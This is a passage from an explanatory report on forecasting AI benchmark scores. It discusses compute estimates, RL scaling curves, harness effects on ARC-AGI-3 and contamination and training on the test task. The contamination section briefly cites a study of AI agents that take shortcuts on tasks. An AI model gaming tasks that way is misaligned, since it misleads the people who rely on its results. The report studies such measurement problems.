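A forecaster can't add a fixed bonus for reasoning training either, because the gain varies between models. RL on the same mathematics problems raised the AIME score of another model, Gemma-3-12B, by only 2.5 points, from 25.9% to 28.4%. That model had already been instruction-tuned, which may have left less to gain.

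### GPT-5 and the missing compute figures

Reasoning techniques can make a newer model score higher with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened with GPT-5. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

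Epoch AI's illustration supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would give similar overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining, which cuts total training compute by a factor of about 9. If both models scored 50% on some test, the compute curve in the example above would give a forecast of 31% for the newer one, 19 points too low. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving in pretraining as a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies between benchmarks.

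OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that it didn't because this would have needed more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, while competitors were already ahead in coding. Both this explanation and the compute comparison are inferences by outsiders.

Extending the past trend in compute would also have given the wrong input for GPT-5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that compute grew about a hundredfold between earlier GPT generations and calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to keep pace. A forecaster who used that figure would have overestimated the compute and left out the gain from reasoning training, and these two errors would have partly cancelled.

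Outsiders don't have even a rough official figure for the training compute of closed models released in 2026. Costa's audit found no compute estimate for any closed 2026 model in its sample, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but it made that forecast about a year before Astra's release.

Some information about RL compute is public, mostly as ratios. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4. They also report that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

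That share may have grown quickly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months, but doubts that this could continue for much more than a year. If RL compute started at 3.75% of pretraining compute, eight months of such growth would raise it to almost four times pretraining compute. A forecaster would then need separate figures for pretraining and RL, because a FLOP may not raise a score by the same amount in each.

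### Two test setups for GPT-6 Astra

A finished model's score on the same test can also vary widely with the scaffold, or harness, used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives September 2026 scores for two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

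| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The scores differ between harnesses by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. A forecast of 70% for Astra that didn't name a harness could have a residual of either −7.3 or +29.9 points.

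OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

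The right harness depends on the forecast. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, since every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use OpenAI's products. ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could run code and wrote its own search programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

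Mixing harnesses also distorts a trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain over Sol of 3.0 on the logit scale. The mixed comparison gives a gain of 9.4, so a forecaster using it would estimate progress at about three times the rate found under a single harness.

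### Accuracy against test-time computation

Forecasters can predict a curve of accuracy against test-time computation instead of a single score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects results for the same model at different reasoning levels and notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. A forecaster could fit a sigmoid to such results, using the number of tokens in place of training compute.

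Under the Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 35.2% with no reasoning effort to 17.5% at low effort, which a rising sigmoid can't reproduce. The maximum setting also cost the least of the six, at about $26,000 compared with $50,000 for no effort, so the effort setting is a poor measure of the computation a run uses, at least in a game where better planning can save moves.

Testers can also spend computation on repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

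1 − (1 − p)^N

The benchmark score is the average of this over all problems, assuming that something such as a program's tests can pick out a correct attempt. Cheng and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, with slightly different sampling settings from their main test:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 32.3% | 54.2% |
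| 16 | 51.4% | 67.2% |
| 64 | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| 256 | 75.9% | 78.9% |
| 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% |

The average score on one attempt isn't enough to predict the rest of the column. If the base model had a 15.7% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would score 49% with 4 attempts and 93% with 16. The actual scores are much lower because the model solves some problems often and others almost never.

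With 1,024 attempts, the base model overtook the version with RL, but by only two problems out of 30, and the RL version stayed ahead on AIME 2025. On both tests, the advantage from RL first grew with the number of attempts and then shrank, and at 1,024 attempts it was smaller than at one. A gain measured on single attempts can therefore understate the gain for a system that makes a few attempts and overstate it for one that makes about a thousand.

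### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues looked for a curve that would predict the result of a long RL run from its early part. Theirs has the form

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of solutions that are correct, C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. This is the same logistic curve in log compute as before, but it describes one model during one kind of training.

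One study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's run and extended it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, it fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The study reports that the later results closely followed both curves. Its error margin of ±2 points for the ceiling measures the variation between three separate runs, not the error of these extrapolations.

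Predicting performance at twice the compute is an easy test if the curve has already flattened. For example, if R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, B is 2 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, the curve gives 58.8% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 59.7% at 100,000. A forecast of no change would be off by less than one percentage point.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Developers can use such curves to choose between recipes, but outsiders who don't know another company's recipe can't assume its model has the same ceiling.

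Most of these forecasts were for 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues found that scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the score on the held-out problems continued to improve.

Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on separate benchmarks. They fitted Khatri's sigmoid curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The curve and the line fitted the early results almost equally well. Later, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included coding levelled off like the sigmoid. The early fits did not show which would happen. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for averages over benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning.

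Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give a reason for using the straight line. Most of their runs ended before the curve flattened, so the data could not determine a ceiling. They also tried to connect the two stages of training. Their formula is

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, f(L) is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, and g is the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. g depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T. If f(L) is 50% and g is 6 points, a model with a tenth of the reference RL compute should score 44%.

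They developed the formula on small models that play chess, because full sweeps of pretraining and RL would cost too much with ordinary language models. The models learned from human games, then from written-out lines of play, and finally through RL on chess puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted the order of the models' scores after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.99 at the highest reference compute. It predicted their scores before RL less closely.

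A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints. This is encouraging for a developer that keeps its data and recipe fixed, but it doesn't give outsiders a usable formula for closed models, because they don't know the RL compute or the pretraining loss.

### Using other benchmark scores

Observational scaling laws predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, which already reflect its reasoning training. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, other benchmark scores predicted a model's results better than pretraining compute did. But a formula fitted to older models can still fail, because reasoning training can change how scores on different benchmarks relate to each other.

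After the extra training, the three versions of Qwen3-14B score within a point of each other on MATH500, but their AIME scores differ by up to 30 points and their LiveCodeBench scores by up to 18. No formula that uses only MATH500 scores could predict these differences. AIME 2025 would be a much better input for forecasting AIME 2024, since Cheng and colleagues found that the versions ranked in the same order on both.

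Reasoning training usually helps more with mathematics than with recall of facts. A formula fitted to older models will therefore tend to overestimate a reasoning model's knowledge score when predicting it from a mathematics score, and to underestimate its mathematics score when predicting it from a knowledge score.

The scoring method can exaggerate this. On HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exam questions, all four versions of Qwen3-14B score between 36% and 37%. Cheng and colleagues scored that test by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models could not reason before answering. On two other tests, the version that imitated solutions scored exactly 0%, probably because the scoring program could not use its answers.

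The preregistered test of observational scaling laws can't show how serious the problem is, because it covered base models collected by 1 September 2024, just before reasoning training became common. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low for a related reason.

A forecaster can check for the problem by comparing the residuals of reasoning models with those of older models. If the reasoning models mostly score above the forecast, they need their own intercept, and perhaps their own weights. Estimating these requires target-test scores from several reasoning models. The input scores should also come from the same effort setting as the forecast, because results at low effort may be a poor guide to performance at maximum effort.

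## Contamination and tuning for the benchmark

A model can score above its forecast because it had better data or reasoning training, or because its developer prepared it, deliberately or not, for that particular test. The positive residual looks the same in either case, so a forecaster needs other evidence to tell these causes apart.

### Four causes of a high score

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data, so the model may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Developers try to filter out such text, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, notes that paraphrased questions get past filters that search for matching text. Datasets derived from a benchmark can also include its content without copying it exactly. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 found that frontier models had been trained on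 some of the problems. Those problems come from public software projects, so a model could learn a fix from the project itself even if the benchmark was not in its training data.

Training on the test task means training on material that resembles the benchmark's task but doesn't include its questions. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions from other exams to the training data. The model then gets better at this kind of question in general.

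A developer can also train several versions of a model and release the one with the best benchmark score. Some of that version's lead will be luck.

Finally, the model may really be better at the skill. These causes can overlap, but they tend to leave different patterns:

| Cause | Fresh questions of the same kind | Other tests of the same skill | Over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination | Most of the advantage disappears | Little advantage | Usually starts after the questions are published |
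| Training on the test task | Advantage remains | Advantage mainly on tests with a similar format | Starts when developers adopt the practice |
| Choosing versions by score | The lucky part disappears | Little advantage from the lucky part | Can start as soon as developers can run the test |
| Real gain in the skill | Advantage remains | Advantage in other formats too | Need not follow the benchmark's publication |

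Checking the training data is more direct, but usually only the developer can do it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including items from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The researchers looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check can find copied questions in those training tasks, but not in the pretraining text.

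### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested how much of the progress in benchmark scores came from training on the test task. They compared base models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, using 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores.

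They fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is pretraining compute and c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. After this training, the newer models' advantage was 0.5 points on each benchmark and not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from it, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

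Three passes over the 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions would add less than 0.01% to the training compute of Llama 2 7B. A curve that predicts scores from compute therefore can't account for training on the test task, even when the compute estimate is exact.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of only the older models on the task data. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the gaps between older and newer models. Training both older and newer models on the task data removed the gap between them.

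Scores after the extra training still rose steadily with pretraining compute, and the equation accounted for 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K. The training therefore didn't hide all the real differences between the models, and a large general advantage in the newer models should also have remained visible. However, if the extra examples teach the older models the mathematics that the newer ones already know, the method can't separate a real gain in mathematics from training on the test task.

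### The effect of question format

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of the questions to see whether contamination could explain the gaps. They compared the multiple-choice format, which lists the options, with the "cloze" format from the model-ladder experiment, which scores each option's text separately. These are the gaps between older and newer models at equal compute:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after the same extra training |
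| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had some advantage in the cloze format too. On MMLU, switching to cloze also reduced the gap to 0.8 points. This is good evidence that the newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions. That skill may also help explain why Llama 3 8B did better on MMLU than its size and number of training tokens implied but no better on HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score with the cloze format.

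Much of the scatter between model families may have the same explanation. Before the extra training, Qwen1.5 did better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Afterwards, all three followed very similar curves. The improvement since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of compute also shrank to between a fifth and a sixth of its original size.

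Forecasts of released models' scores still have to include the effect of this preparation. On GSM8K, a curve fitted to older models would have underestimated newer models' scores by about 19 points on average. A term like θ corrects the forecast if developers continue to prepare their models to the same extent. The comparison covers base models up to May 2024, so forecasters should not apply its values of θ to current reasoning models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report similar findings for five harder benchmarks and for 36 instruction-tuned or chat models.

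A developer can make the curve easier to extend by training small models on the task. Before this training, the older models' MMLU scores started to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After training on 64,000 examples, they started to rise at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and a straight line in log compute explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. The training reveals differences between models that would otherwise all score at chance. But the resulting curve would overestimate the score of a large model that hasn't had this training.

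### Rewriting GSM8K

Testing a model on new questions is a more direct way to check for memorised answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The writers could not use language models, and the researchers kept the problems private.

The researchers checked whether GSM1k was harder than GSM8K, since harder problems would also lower scores. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have seen GSM8K in training, scored about the same on both sets.

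| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a small drop may be due to chance. The results for whole model families are more convincing, because almost all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, whatever their size.

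The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the data for that model alone. Memorisation also can't raise a high score as much as a low one, since a model that can solve 93% of the problems unaided can gain at most 7 points from it.

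GSM1k can't detect training on the test task, because practice on similar problems raises scores on new ones too. Three of the newer base models in the comparison at equal compute (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) scored an average of 3.7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Four of the older ones (the three Llama 2 models and Pythia-12B) scored an average of 0.8 points lower. The difference is about 3 points, so memorised questions probably explain only a small part of the 19-point gap on GSM8K.

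A drop on fresh questions does not prove contamination. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, assuming that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has seen. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that information about the solutions reached it through the model that graded its reasoning during training. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability but showed almost no drop, although their training data contained a few GSM8K examples.

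Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones, but the results are harder to interpret. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores considerably. Such a shift could mean that the model had memorised the original wording, or just that small changes easily disrupt its reasoning.

### Choosing which version to report

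Suppose a developer has ten equally capable versions of a model and reports the highest score. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true ability. For models that score about 50%, that adds:

| Questions | Standard error | Average gain from reporting the best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 14 points |
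| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 1.5 points |

The actual gain would probably be smaller, because all the versions answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. If the versions differ in ability, part of the top-scoring version's lead is real and will remain on another test.

Developers can also be selective about what they submit to a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), according to Kearns, that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. This matters for forecasts like those of Pimpale and colleagues, which convert an Arena rating into a benchmark score. If selective reporting raised all ratings by the same amount, the fitted curve would account for it. But if selective reporting became more common over time, newer models' ratings would be too high relative to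 those of older models, and their forecast scores would be too high as well.

### A test for AIME 2025

The authors of the capability-boundary method, Zhang and colleagues, looked for contamination by comparing models released before and after the AIME 2025 exam on 6 February 2025. They assumed that scores on AIME 2025 and MATH-500 both follow sigmoids in training compute. In that case, the logits of the two scores should lie roughly on a straight line. They fitted

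logit(AIME 2025) = α + β·logit(MATH-500) + γ·after

where "after" is 1 for models released after the exam and 0 for earlier ones. MATH-500 is older than all the models, so any of them could have seen its questions. Only the later models could have seen the AIME 2025 questions before release, so contamination with those questions should make γ positive.

For example, suppose α = −1.39 and β = 1. A model that scores 80% on MATH-500 has a logit of 1.39, so its forecast for AIME 2025 is 50% if it came out before the exam. If γ is 0.3, a later model with the same MATH-500 score has a forecast of 57%.

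Zhang and colleagues used 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fell in the range covered by both groups. The estimated shift was positive, with a p-value of 0.15. If the true shift were zero, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 15% of the time, assuming the test was two-sided. They found no clear overall evidence of inflated scores but concluded that modest contamination was still possible.

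A two-sided p-value of 0.15 means the estimate is about 1.44 standard errors above zero, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 2.36 times the estimate. The data are therefore compatible with no shift and with a shift more than twice as large as the estimate. If the estimate were 0.3, as in the example, the interval would be −0.11 to 0.71, and the later model's forecast would range from 47% to 67%.

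Even a very low p-value would not have shown contamination, because reasoning training spread during the same period and can raise AIME scores much more than MATH-500 scores. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, two versions of Qwen3-14B with almost equal MATH-500 scores differed by 1.24 logits on AIME 2024. Choosing model versions by their AIME 2025 scores would also raise γ.

Contamination could also be present without producing a clear shift. If it raised the logit by 1 for one in five later models and did not affect the others, the average shift would be only 0.2. Some models released soon after the exam had probably finished training before it, which would lower the average further. Later models may also have seen more copies of the MATH-500 questions than earlier ones. Their forecasts for AIME 2025 would then be too high, which would lower γ.

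### Residuals as a detector

A residual is easy to calculate, and a large positive one on a single benchmark is a good reason to investigate. But contamination may raise a score too little to stand out. The biggest drop on GSM1k was 8 points, while the capability model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had a typical error of 9.9 points on individual scores. Some large residuals will also occur by chance. If that study's errors were normally distributed, about 30 of its 1,324 scores would be more than two standard deviations above the forecast even without contamination.

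Specialised skill produces the same pattern. Claude's positive residuals in software engineering, for example, fit Anthropic's emphasis on coding. A forecaster who treated every positive residual as evidence of leaked questions would penalise developers for improving the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Results on several other coding tests, particularly those with new problems and a different format, help distinguish skill from leakage, because a model that has only memorised one benchmark should not do unusually well on the others.

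A small or negative residual doesn't rule out contamination. The best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was below Pimpale and colleagues' forecast, even though frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

Observational scaling laws have no term for contamination, so contamination of the input benchmarks can hide contamination of the target. In the AIME example, suppose a model released before the exam would score 80% on MATH-500 and 50% on AIME 2025 without contamination. A later model has the same ability, but leaked questions raise its scores to 90% and 60%. With no γ term, an input of 80% on MATH-500 would give an AIME forecast of 50% and a residual of +10 points for the later model. Its inflated score of 90% instead gives a forecast of 69% and a residual of −9 points, so the contaminated model appears to have done worse than expected.
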